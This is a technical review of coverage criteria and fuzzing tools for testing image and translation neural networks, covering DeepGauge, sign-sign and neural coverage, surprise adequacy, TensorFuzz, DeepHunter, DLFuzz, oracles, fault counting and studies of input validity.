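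Suppose a neuron's activations on the training data run from 0 to 10, and the tester divides this range into five equal sections (0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on). Three tests give activations of 1, 3 and 12. The first two fall in different sections and the third is above the range, so multisection coverage is 2/5, or 40 percent. The tests reach the region above the range but not the one below it, so boundary coverage is 1/2, or 50 percent. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper region, so it is 1/1, or 100 percent.

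If this is a ReLU neuron, its boundary coverage can never exceed 50 percent, because a ReLU neuron can't have an activation below 0.

The number of tests also limits multisection coverage. Each input gives a neuron one activation, which falls in at most one of its sections. With 10,000 sections per neuron and 5,000 test images, coverage can't exceed 50 percent. Using these numbers, Ma and colleagues measured coverage of 13.5 percent in VGG-19 and 22.8 percent in ResNet-50, two large image classifiers.

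Adversarial examples did raise coverage under the finer criteria. When Ma and colleagues added one kind of adversarial image to the MNIST test set, multisection coverage of LeNet-4 rose from 39.7 to 52.3 percent with 10,000 sections, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1 to 16.2 percent. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a better chance of detecting defects. But the added images doubled the test set to 20,000, and they didn't test the effect of adding 10,000 ordinary images instead. Part of the rise in multisection coverage probably came from having more tests.

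### Groups of neurons in a layer

DeepGauge also includes two criteria based on the most active neurons in each layer. Top-*k* neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test. As with DeepXplore's scaling, whether a neuron counts as covered depends on the other neurons in its layer, and the most active neuron always counts, however weak its activation.

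The other criterion, top-*k* neuron patterns, records the *k* most active neurons in every layer for each test. These neurons together form the test's pattern, and the criterion counts the distinct patterns. In VGG-19, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 patterns even with *k* = 1, so the criterion did little more than count the images. It was more informative in LeNet-1, where 10,000 images produced only 76 patterns.

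Combinatorial criteria track which neurons are active together. They partly address the problem with the picture of the clown, since covering "nose" and "red" on separate images is no longer enough. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treats a neuron as on if its activation is above 0 and off otherwise. Two neurons then have four possible combinations of states, and *t* neurons have 2ᵗ. Dense coverage is the share of these combinations that the tests produce, counted across all groups of *t* neurons in a layer. Sparse coverage is the share of groups for which the tests produce every combination.

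Their example has four neurons and four tests:

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off | off |
| B | off | on | off | on |
| C | on | off | on | off |
| D | on | on | on | on |

The four neurons form six pairs with 24 combinations. Neurons 1 and 3 always have the same state, as do neurons 2 and 4, so each of these two pairs lacks two combinations. Dense coverage is 20/24 (83 percent) and sparse coverage is 4/6 (67 percent). Without test D, dense coverage would be 16/24 (67 percent), but sparse coverage would be 0, since three tests can't produce all four combinations for any pair.

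The experiments used two digit classifiers with 160 and 316 hidden neurons. Ma, Zhang and colleagues first made 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 1,000 images, and found failures for 266 of the images. They then sampled 50 of the remaining images and generated new tests to cover pairs of neurons. About 10 percent of these tests were adversarial examples, compared with none from random testing. The comparison exaggerates the advantage because random testing had already found no failures for those 50 images.

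Neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the activations as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into on and off. Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Some concern the properties of a layer's distribution of activations that a criterion should capture, and others concern practical use. They designed NLC to meet all eight. It treats a whole layer as one unit and measures how much its neurons vary, separately and together, across the tests:

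cov(*i*, *j*) = average over the tests of (*a*ᵢ − mean of *a*ᵢ) × (*a*ⱼ − mean of *a*ⱼ)

score of a layer = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and the formula omits scaling for layer size. When *i* and *j* are the same neuron, the covariance is that neuron's variance, the average squared distance from its mean activation. When they are different neurons, the covariance is positive if their activations tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The network's NLC is the sum of its layers' scores.

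### Connections between layers

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which tests each condition's effect on a decision separately, to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. The neuron in the earlier layer is the condition and the neuron in the later layer is the decision. Two tests cover the pair if:

1. the condition neuron is active on one test and inactive on the other;
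2. every other neuron in the condition's layer keeps its state;
3. the decision neuron also switches between active and inactive.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of neuron pairs that the tests cover in this way. The name refers to the sign of a neuron's weighted sum, which determines whether a ReLU neuron is active.

The second rule is weaker than its counterpart in MC/DC. A true condition in a program can't become more true, but an active neuron can change by any amount and still count as active. An example from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* shows the consequence. A decision neuron receives three activations and computes the sum

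2*a*₁ − 7*a*₂ + *a*₃

On one input the activations are 0.4, 0 and 0, so the decision neuron's weighted sum is 0.8. On another they are 0, 2 and 0, so the sum is −14, and both neuron 1 and the decision neuron switch off. Neuron 2 counts as active both times, because its own weighted sum goes from exactly 0 to 2 and the definition treats 0 as active. The two inputs therefore cover the pair of neuron 1 and the decision neuron. But neuron 2 caused the decision neuron to switch off. If only neuron 1 had changed, the sum would have dropped to 0 and the decision neuron would still have counted as active. Sign-sign coverage therefore shows that two neurons switched together, but not that one affected the other.

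Sun and colleagues defined three variants in which a large change in value replaces the switch in the condition neuron, the decision neuron or both. The tester decides how large the change must be, for example a doubling.

On ten small digit classifiers, their test generator covered between 86.7 and 100 percent of the neuron pairs. Between 5.8 and 18.9 percent of its test pairs revealed adversarial examples. They also proved that a test set with full sign-sign coverage has full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because every decision neuron must be active on one of its two tests. The reverse is not true, so sign-sign coverage is the stricter criterion. But Inozemtseva and Holmes found that stricter code coverage didn't correlate more strongly with mutants killed, so strictness alone is weak evidence of quality.

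Path coverage extends the idea from two layers to the whole network. *NPC* (2022) identifies the neurons in each layer that matter most for the network's decision on a given input, and joins them into a critical decision path. It also merges the paths of similar inputs into an abstract path that represents their shared decision logic. Some abstraction is unavoidable, because a network with five layers of 100 neurons has 100⁵, or 10 billion, ways to pick just one neuron from each layer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes two versions of path coverage. The structure-based version measures how many of the paths the tests take, and the activation-based version measures how thoroughly the tests vary the activations along each path.

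Causal coverage tries to establish how neurons influence later neurons, which sign-sign coverage leaves uncertain. According to *DL_CC*, a code repository by ZhenlanJi, it estimates this influence with causal inference and scores a test set by how many new causal relations the set provides. The repository reports better results than earlier criteria on natural inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a trigger that an attacker has trained the network to respond to.

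### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that the earlier criteria reveal little about individual inputs. If each neuron's training range is divided into *k* sections, an input scores 1/*k* when all its activations are within those ranges and less when some are outside, but the score doesn't show how far outside they are. They argued that tests should be diverse relative to the training data, because networks are more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

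An input's activation trace consists of the activations of a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. Surprise adequacy measures how unusual that trace is compared with the traces of the training data. It has two forms.

The likelihood-based form estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. It places a small bell-shaped curve on each training trace, averages the curves' heights at the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm of that average. A trace in a sparse region gets a high value.

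The distance-based form works only for classifiers. It finds the training example *r* whose trace is closest to that of the input *x*, among the examples that the network assigns to the same class as *x*:

surprise(*x*) = (distance from *x* to *r*) / (distance from *r* to the nearest training example of another class)

If *x* is 3 units from *r*, and *r* is 6 units from the nearest example of another class, the surprise is 0.5. If *x* is instead 9 units from *r*, the surprise is 1.5.

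To compute surprise coverage from these values, the tester chooses an upper limit and divides the interval from 0 to that limit into equal buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, tests with surprises of 0.5 and 1.5 fall into different buckets and cover 50 percent. With a limit of 10, both fall into the lowest of the four buckets and cover 25 percent.

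The limit is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum and very surprising inputs are often irrelevant. A photo of a traffic sign would have high surprise for a classifier of animal photos, but it wouldn't help test the classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that are surprising, but only up to a limit. They also noted that one input can fall into only one bucket, whereas one test of a program can cover many statements.

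*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) describes two weaknesses. First, the result depends heavily on the choice of layer. In one case from the original work, surprise separated unusual inputs from ordinary ones with a score of 0.99 in the best layer and 0.82 in another, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Second, surprise can change a lot when someone retrains the same network from a different random starting point, in which case surprise coverage partly reflects the randomness of one training run.

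### What the criteria cost

Most single-neuron criteria need only a few comparisons for each neuron and test. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl noted in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that the time and memory these criteria need grow in proportion to the number of neurons and the number of tests. They estimated 11.9 megabytes of coverage data for one test of a model with 100 million parameters. That estimate allows one bit per parameter, although the criteria count neurons. Finer sections increase the time and memory needed. With 10,000 sections per neuron, ResNet-50's 94,059 neurons have about 941 million sections. The DeepGauge experiments ran on a cluster with 196 gigabytes of memory per machine.

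Criteria that combine neurons grow much faster. The table gives the number of items for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

| What the criterion counts | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold | 4,096 |
| Regions outside the training range | 8,192 |
| Sections of the training range, with *k* = 1,000 | 4,096,000 |
| Covariances, for NLC | 16,777,216 |
| Pairs with neurons in a next layer of the same size, for sign-sign coverage | 16,777,216 |
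| On-off combinations of two neurons | 33,546,240 |
| On-off combinations of three neurons | About 92 billion |
| On-off combinations of the whole layer | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with 1,234 digits |

In a layer of this size, covering combinations of two neurons is manageable but covering combinations of three is not, and no test set could cover every combination of the whole layer. Sun and colleagues discuss a stricter criterion, safety coverage, which requires a test for every possible pattern of active and inactive neurons in the network. They compare it to covering every path through a program and consider it intractable.

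Finding the tests is the slowest part of sign-sign coverage. Two ordinary images rarely differ in the state of exactly one neuron in a large layer, so the tester has to construct suitable inputs. Sun and colleagues did this with linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. It suits ReLU networks because the network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off. Each solution took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds on a laptop for networks with a few hundred neurons. At half a second each, the 16.8 million pairs in the table would take 97 days, and the calculations for a larger network would be slower.

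They therefore tried using only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron. In the small networks, this gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples. It would also reduce the pairs in the table to 40,960. For VGG-16, a large image classifier, they replaced linear programming with a gradient search and sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups. Both changes make the method usable at that scale, but the coverage percentage no longer describes the whole network.

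The memory NLC needs depends on what counts as a neuron. A convolutional layer that produces 64 grids of 224 by 224 activations has about 3.2 million separate activations. Their covariances would fill about 41 terabytes at four bytes each. Averaging each grid into a single neuron leaves only 4,096 covariances but loses local detail.

The computation needed for distance-based surprise grows with the number of tests multiplied by the number of training examples. MNIST, with 10,000 tests and 60,000 training images, requires about 600 million distances. ImageNet, with 50,000 tests and about 1.4 million training images, requires about 70 billion. Weiss and colleagues reduced the computing time by up to 97 percent with a more efficient program, and reduced it further by comparing tests with only a sample of the training data. On MNIST, the sampled versions gave comparable results.

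Developers also have to repeat this work for each new version of a network, and they retrain their networks often. Byun and colleagues proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on the network being tested. A separate model compresses each input into a few numbers, and the tester divides the range of each number into sections. Coverage is the share of all combinations of sections that the tests reach. With two numbers and ten sections each, there are 100 combinations. The tester can reuse the measurement for every new version of the network, but it doesn't measure what happens inside any of them.

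### Formal properties, and a critique of NLC

Researchers in ordinary software testing had already worked out what a measure of test adequacy should satisfy. Zhu and colleagues (1997) give five axioms for a measure between 0 and 1:

1. An empty test set scores 0.
2. A test set containing every possible input scores 1.
3. Adding tests never lowers the score. This property is called monotonicity.
4. As a test set grows, its score approaches the score of all the tests combined.
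5. The more a program has been tested, the less a given set of further tests can add.

Multisection coverage satisfies monotonicity, since a section stays covered once a test has reached it. The order of the tests doesn't affect the final coverage. Boundary coverage can fail the second axiom, because no input can make a ReLU neuron's output negative.

Sparse combinatorial coverage and sign-sign coverage break the fifth axiom. In the four-neuron example, the first three tests left sparse coverage at 0 and the fourth raised it to 67 percent. Under sign-sign coverage, two inputs can cover a neuron pair together when neither covers anything alone. MC/DC also breaks this axiom and is still useful for aviation software, so breaking it isn't a serious defect. Monotonicity is more basic, because a new test can't undo what earlier tests have exercised.

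Satisfying the axioms doesn't make a criterion useful. The fraction of possible inputs that have been tested satisfies all five but is worthless as a guide. Byun and colleagues also proposed three practical measures: how well the selected tests reveal failures, how closely they resemble the inputs expected in use, and how much the network improves after retraining on them. In their experiments, the results depended strongly on the dataset, the network and each criterion's settings.

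NLC has the opposite problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critique presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering, acknowledges that NLC performs well in experiments but argues that it departs from core principles of coverage criteria, including monotonicity and independence from test order.

The first objection is that NLC can fall when tests are added. Suppose a layer has one neuron, and two tests give it activations of 10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

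Yuan and colleagues avoided such drops by updating NLC only when the new value is higher. But this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tester runs the tests with ±10 first, the score reaches 100, and the tests with ±5 don't change it. In the reverse order, the score is 25 after the first two tests and 62.5 after all four. The critique also confirmed by experiment that NLC can depend on test order.

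NLC also has no known maximum, so a tester can't use a score of, say, 62.5 to judge how much remains untested or decide when to stop. Scores from different networks aren't comparable, because multiplying every activation in a layer by 10 multiplies all the covariances by 100. For the same reason, a layer with large activations can dominate the total.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* adds that NLC doesn't fully account for the properties of the covariance matrix, the table of all covariances in a layer. One problem follows from the formula. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1. If they vary independently, their covariance is 0 and the layer scores 1 + 1 = 2. If they always have equal activations, their covariance is 1 and the layer scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The second set of tests explores fewer combinations of activations but scores twice as high.

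The critique's remaining objection is to the ranking of test sets used as the correct answer in the experiments that favored NLC. If that ranking doesn't match how well the test sets detect defects, a criterion can reproduce it without measuring that ability.

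## Fuzzing loops for neural networks and what they count as a fault

A coverage criterion can also guide the search for new tests. From 2018, several tools put activations in the place of executed code in a loop like AFL's. With a digit classifier, one round goes as follows:

1. The fuzzer picks a seed that the network classifies correctly, such as an image of a 4. If the network already misread the seed, a wrong answer on an altered copy would reveal little.
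2. It alters the image slightly, for example by adding noise or rotating it a few degrees.
3. It runs the network on the altered image and records the answer and the activations.
4. It updates coverage according to the criterion that the tester chose.
5. It applies the oracle. If the network no longer answers "4", the fuzzer saves the image as a failure.
6. If the answer is still "4" and the image raised coverage, the image joins the queue as a new seed. The fuzzer discards the rest and returns to step 1.

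AFL may corrupt an image file in any way, because an image viewer should handle any file without crashing. A fuzzer for a classifier has less freedom in step 2. If an alteration turns the 4 into a 9, then "9" is the correct answer, and step 5 wrongly reports a failure.

### TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and DLFuzz

Three early tools fill in the steps differently.

| | TensorFuzz | DeepHunter | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
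| How it alters an image | Random noise | Random transformations, such as blurring or rotation | Small steps along a gradient |
| What counts as new coverage | Activations far from all earlier ones | A rise in neuron coverage or one of DeepGauge's criteria | A rise in neuron coverage |
| What counts as a failure | A numerical error, or disagreement with a compressed copy of the network | A changed answer | A changed answer |

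*TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) treats the activations of chosen neurons as a vector. An input brings new coverage if its vector is farther than a set distance from every vector kept so far. Suppose the tester records two neurons and sets the distance to 2, and earlier inputs gave the vectors (1, 2) and (4, 6). A new input that gives (4, 4.5) is only 1.5 from the nearest vector, so TensorFuzz doesn't keep it. One that gives (1, 5) is 3 from the nearest, so TensorFuzz adds it to the queue. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would reject both inputs, because earlier inputs already activated both neurons.

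The rule detects new combinations of activations, but it needs a suitable distance. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) uses 5 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures, and 500 for networks trained on ImageNet. The number of kept vectors has no maximum and depends on the order of the tests. With one neuron and a distance of 2, if the activations are 0, 1.5 and 3 in that order, the rule keeps 0 and 3. If 1.5 comes first, the rule keeps only 1.5.

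DeepHunter, by Xie and colleagues (2019), tries to preserve an image's label by limiting its transformations. It allows only one geometric change per image, such as a rotation or a shift. Changes to pixel values must either affect fewer than 2 percent of the pixels or change no pixel by more than 20 percent of the brightness range. In a 784-pixel MNIST digit, up to 15 pixels may change by any amount, or all of them may change by up to 51 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

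Counting how many pixels a mutation changes is only a rough way to check that an image's label still applies. Yuan and colleagues point out that erasing most of a thin "1" makes the digit unreadable while changing few pixels, and that it stays readable after rotation and rescaling, which change more.

DLFuzz, by Guo and colleagues (2018), adapts DeepXplore's gradient search to a single network. It changes the image in the direction that raises this score:

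score = (probabilities of the likeliest other classes) − (probability of the original class) + λ × (activations of chosen neurons)

If the network gives "4" a probability of 0.90, "9" 0.06 and "7" 0.03, the first two terms come to 0.09 − 0.90 = −0.81. When the probabilities move to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.03, the terms come to 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18, and the network's answer changes to "9". DLFuzz also limits the size of each change, but Riccio and Tonella (2022) note in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that many small changes can still add up to a large one.

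Guo and colleagues reported that DLFuzz generated 135 to 585 percent more adversarial examples than DeepXplore in about 20 percent less time. The two tools use different search methods throughout, so the comparison doesn't show what coverage contributed.

### How much the criterion matters to the loop

Yuan and colleagues ran TensorFuzz, DeepHunter and their own tool, DeepWalk, in a common setup. DeepWalk uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images, instead of editing pixels. It changes the short list of numbers from which the model generates an image, and a small change can turn a standing dog into one lying down. Each tool ran for six hours on ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures. The table gives the number of failing images for three choices of coverage.

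| Tool | Neuron coverage | TensorFuzz's distance rule | Neural coverage (NLC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 96 | 4,979 |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 1,733 | 22,311 |
| DeepWalk | 19,679 | 3,209 | 65,387 |

When both were guided by neuron coverage, DeepHunter found almost ten times as many failing images as TensorFuzz, so the alterations matter a great deal. The criterion also matters, since all three tools found the most failures with NLC. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to NLC's better response to the network's behavior, but part of the difference may arise simply because NLC is a continuous score that can keep rising, so a loop guided by it can keep adding images to the queue.

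Neuron coverage gives a much weaker signal when there are many seeds. The training images used as seeds already covered 59.7 percent of ResNet-50's neurons. TensorFuzz raised this to 60.1 percent and DeepHunter to 62.5 percent. Neither tool raised boundary coverage, which counts activations outside the training range, once images with impossible pixel values were removed. A loop that only keeps images that raise boundary coverage therefore never adds a valid image to its queue, so it is no better than altering the original seeds at random.

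Every run in the table used a coverage criterion, so the figures can't show whether any criterion is better than no guidance. Testing that would require a run with the same alterations but with the coverage check switched off.

Speed also depends on how the loop uses the hardware. A graphics processor can run a network on many images in one pass, but a loop that handles one image at a time leaves most of that capacity unused. Processing images in batches gives the fuzzer more attempts per hour, regardless of how useful its coverage signal is.

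### Four kinds of oracle

Most of these tools assume that a small alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. This is a metamorphic relation like the one in DeepTest, and it requires no labels beyond those the seeds already have. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that passing every such test doesn't establish that a system is free of bugs. A classifier might label every rotated copy of an ordinary 4 correctly and still fail on a style of handwriting that no rotation produces.

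A second oracle is disagreement between models, which DeepXplore used. It also works for tasks without fixed labels. Yuan and colleagues tested two translation networks by translating English sentences into German and back. They counted a failure when the result scored zero on a standard measure of overlap with the original. One generated sentence, "A black dog carrying a metal to a man", came back as "A black dog is holding a man". At least one of the networks lost part of the meaning, but the test doesn't identify which. The original sentence is also so odd that its correct translation isn't obvious.

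A fuzzer can detect numerical errors without a label or a second model. If a calculation produces infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the value computers use for undefined results such as infinity divided by infinity, something has gone wrong whatever the image shows. This check is the closest equivalent to Miller's crash test.

The fourth kind is a written specification. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system against such rules. One rule forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An input that breaks the rule is a failure by definition. Such rules are possible because the inputs are quantities like distance and speed. Nobody has written down which combinations of 784 pixel values make a 4, so specifications for image classifiers usually fall back on the seed's label:

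for every image *x*′ within distance δ of *x*, answer(*x*′) = answer(*x*)

This turns the assumption about unchanged labels into an exact requirement, which is only as good as the choice of δ and distance measure.

### What TensorFuzz found

To test whether TensorFuzz could find numerical errors, Odena and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a deliberately poor implementation of the loss, the formula that computes the network's error. The classifier reached 98 percent accuracy, and no image in MNIST caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found altered images that did. A random search without coverage guidance found none, so this is one of the few experiments that show a clear benefit from guidance. Odena and colleagues also used TensorFuzz to expose broken loss functions in popular public code.

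A common mistake shows how such an error can stay hidden. Classifiers turn their raw outputs into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. The usual 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and e⁸⁹ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸. If a raw output reaches 89, its exponential becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. The code works for every image whose raw outputs stay lower. Subtracting the largest raw output from all of them first fixes the error and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is a fault in the ordinary sense, because a specific line of code causes these failures and correcting it removes them all.

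The second experiment tested quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network can run faster or on smaller devices. Odena and colleagues reduced the numbers in a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16. The two versions agreed on every image in the MNIST test set. But for 70 percent of the seeds it tried, TensorFuzz found an altered image on which they disagreed, even with a limit on how much any pixel could change.

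Yuan and colleagues later tested three versions of a larger network with some or all layers reduced to 8 bits. Accuracy fell only from 58.59 percent to between 58.32 and 58.37 percent, yet DeepWalk reported 139,122 to 165,065 failures per version. Many of a network's answers can therefore change with little effect on its average accuracy.

Disagreements between a network and its quantized copy resemble ordinary bugs because developers intend the copy to behave like the original, which can serve as the specification. But they fit the idea of a fault less well than numerical errors do. Rounding always shifts the boundaries between classes a little, as in DeepXplore's near-copies of LeNet-1, and for an image close to a boundary, the rounded network may be right and the original wrong. No single correction short of using more bits removes all the disagreements.

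### From failing inputs to faults

Studies of neural network testing use "fault" for several different things.

| What the study counts | Example | Failure or fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | An ordinary photo of a cat that the network labels "dog" | Failure |
| Adversarial example | A slightly altered copy of a correctly classified photo that gets a wrong label | Failure, produced on purpose |
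| Cluster of similar failures | Forty misread images of thin, slanted 7s | Possible sign of one fault |
| Defect in training code or data | Wrong labels on part of the training set | Fault |
| Mutant | A copy of the network trained with a deliberately unsuitable setting | Artificial fault |

A single wrong answer from a neural network is less significant than a single crash in a program. Developers who release a classifier with 99 percent accuracy accept that it fails on about one image in a hundred. Adversarial examples are also easy to produce in bulk, so their number depends largely on how long the search runs. Many papers still report individual failing images as faults, including the 19,679 "faults" that DeepWalk found in ResNet-50 with neuron coverage.

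Yuan and colleagues also measured the variety of wrong answers. DeepWalk's fell into 849 classes, compared with 691 for DeepHunter and 297 for TensorFuzz. This is more informative than the raw count, but it doesn't show how many faults there are, because one fault can produce wrong answers in many classes and several can produce wrong answers in the same one.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures. They describe each misclassified image by 512 numbers from a separate image network, its correct class, and the wrong class the model assigned. They then compress these descriptions and look for dense clusters. For ResNet20, a small image classifier, 3,575 misclassified training and test images yielded 177 clusters. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a test set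 detects that fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

To check whether a cluster has a common cause, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85 percent of the images in one cluster, and tested it on the remaining 15 percent. Across the ten largest clusters, ResNet20 then classified 69 percent of the held-out images correctly, compared with 29.8 percent of the images in other clusters. A second network gave similar results (66.6 and 27.7 percent). The gap is good evidence that the failures in a cluster respond to the same repair, but weaker evidence that each cluster has its own cause, because training on some images tends to help with similar images whatever made the network fail on them. The number of clusters also depends on the clustering settings, which the team chose partly by inspection.

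Recent work has adopted this estimate. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, define faults as distinct root causes of failures and call comparisons based on failure counts highly misleading. Their method selects existing images for people to label rather than generating new ones. Among other signals, it uses the network's uncertainty and a score for each visual concept, which estimates how often the network fails on images containing that concept. If a network often failed on pictures with snow, for example, the score for "snow" would be high. The scores at least give the tester a description of what the failures share. The team left neuron coverage and surprise adequacy out of its comparison because earlier studies had found their effectiveness limited.

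### Defects in training, and artificial ones

In the most literal sense, faults are mistakes that developers make while building a network. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from code repositories and a programmers' forum, and interviewed 20 researchers and developers. They classified 375 reports of faults specific to deep learning. The largest category concerns training, including its settings and data. They point out that a network can misbehave even when its code has no bugs, for instance because the training data isn't representative.

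The most common problem was missing preprocessing of the training data, with 33 reports. Another 26 reports concerned arrays of the wrong shape. Shape errors often stop the program, so they can be found without a fuzzer. Other errors are silent. One developer who had loaded images with the color channels in the wrong position didn't understand how the program had run at all.

A fuzzing loop starts from the finished network, so it can't directly trace a failure to such a mistake. A developer can't tell from a misread 4 whether they skipped a preprocessing step, set the learning rate too high or collected too few examples. DeepXplore traced errors to mislabeled 9s, but only by using a second network trained on clean data.

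Mutants avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what the defect is. But two networks trained from different random starting points give somewhat different answers even without an inserted defect, so one changed answer doesn't prove that a test detected the mutant. Jahangirova and Tonella dealt with this by statistically comparing several trained copies of the original and the mutant. According to Riccio and Tonella, test generators guided by mutants can expose more real faults from the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues than generators guided by neuron coverage.

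Mutants are useful stand-ins for real faults only if they resemble them. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) drew real faults from two collections. One collection supplied 21 faults in training settings, ten in the loss function, five in the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and six in preprocessing. These all arise before or during training, so a mutant made by altering a few weights in a trained network has no obvious counterpart among them.

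### When the altered image has no right answer

Suppose a fuzzer darkens an image of a 5 until people see only a black square, and the network answers "3". The fuzzer compares this answer with the seed's label and reports a failure. But the image no longer shows any digit, so the network can't give a correct answer. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the task can confidently assign it one of the available labels. By this definition the black square is invalid, and for an animal classifier, so is even a clear photo of a car.

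A reported failure is real only if the altered image is valid and still has its original label. If the alteration turns the 5 into a readable 3, the image is valid but its label has changed, so the network is correct to classify it as a 3.

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge images from five generators. These were DeepXplore, which they adapted to test a single network; DLFuzz; Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, which use generative models; and DeepJanus, which edits the outlines of digits. The seeds were images of the digit 5 from MNIST and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and images of pizza from ImageNet. The network had given every generated image a different label from its seed's. Two people judged each image, and the analysis left out images on which they disagreed. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of images that people considered valid,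 and the second is the percentage of valid images to which people still gave the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

People could read 90 percent of Sinvad's house-number images, but only 9 percent of the readable ones still showed a 5. So only about 8 percent of the images were real failures, and in the other cases the tool mostly counted it as a fault when the network didn't label some other digit a 5. DLFuzz's tiny changes almost always preserved the label on MNIST, but only half the time on the blurrier house numbers. The study used one seed class per dataset and, for ImageNet, 20 images per tool, so the percentages could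 differ for other classes.

DeepXplore's brightness change, which produced most of its original image results, turned some seed images almost completely white or black. People also disagreed about nearly a third of its house-number images, so human judgment doesn't settle whether the network failed on those.

### Validity without human judges

Automatic checks give very different results. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a generative model on the same data as the network under test. The model estimates how likely an image is to come from that data, and they counted images below a threshold as invalid. They set the threshold using images from an unrelated collection, such as clothes for the digit classifiers. By this measure, an average of 42 percent of the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic,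 were invalid.

The figure depends heavily on the model used to check the tests. For DLFuzz's digits, the first model rejected between 36 and 46 percent of the tests for three classifiers and under 1 percent for the fourth. A second generative model rejected all of them. Yet the people in Riccio and Tonella's study could read every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed. This is probably because MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so faint noise makes an image very unlike the training data without making it hard to read. The 42 percent is therefore the share of tests that one model classifies as unusual, not the share that people can't read.

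The automatic checks can also be too lenient. On ImageNet, the two checkers that Riccio and Tonella used accepted every generated image, including the 40 percent of Sinvad's that people rejected. Those images had realistic textures but showed no recognizable object.

Unusual images can raise coverage, so a fuzzing loop guided by coverage may keep them. Dola and colleagues took 100 valid and 100 invalid images that DeepXplore had made for LeNet-1. The valid images covered 69.2 percent of the neurons, and adding the invalid ones raised this to 80.8 percent. Another 100 valid images might also have raised it, but in 72 percent of all their comparisons, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones.

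A well-written conventional program rejects malformed files, so invalid inputs mostly cover its code for checking and error messages. That code needs testing too, and a crash on a malformed file is a real bug. A typical digit classifier, by contrast, has no separate part for rejecting images and no answer that means "not a digit". The same neurons respond to readable and unreadable images, so a rise in coverage doesn't show which kind caused it.

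Some invalid images can't exist as ordinary image files because they have pixel values outside the range from 0 to 255. Yuan and colleagues found that when nothing in the setup enforced this range, 54 percent of the images from TensorFuzz and 77 percent of those from DeepHunter had values outside it. When NLC guided DeepHunter on one network, removing these images cut the number of failures from 18,371 to 7,446. A fuzzer can spend much of its time on such images unless it forces every pixel value back into the range.

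Retraining a network on failures with bad labels can also harm it. In the same study, a ResNet-50 with 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet improved to 78.9 percent after training on DeepHunter's failures, but fell to 72.2 percent after training on DeepTest's. DeepTest may apply several geometric changes to one image, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to images that no longer matched their labels.

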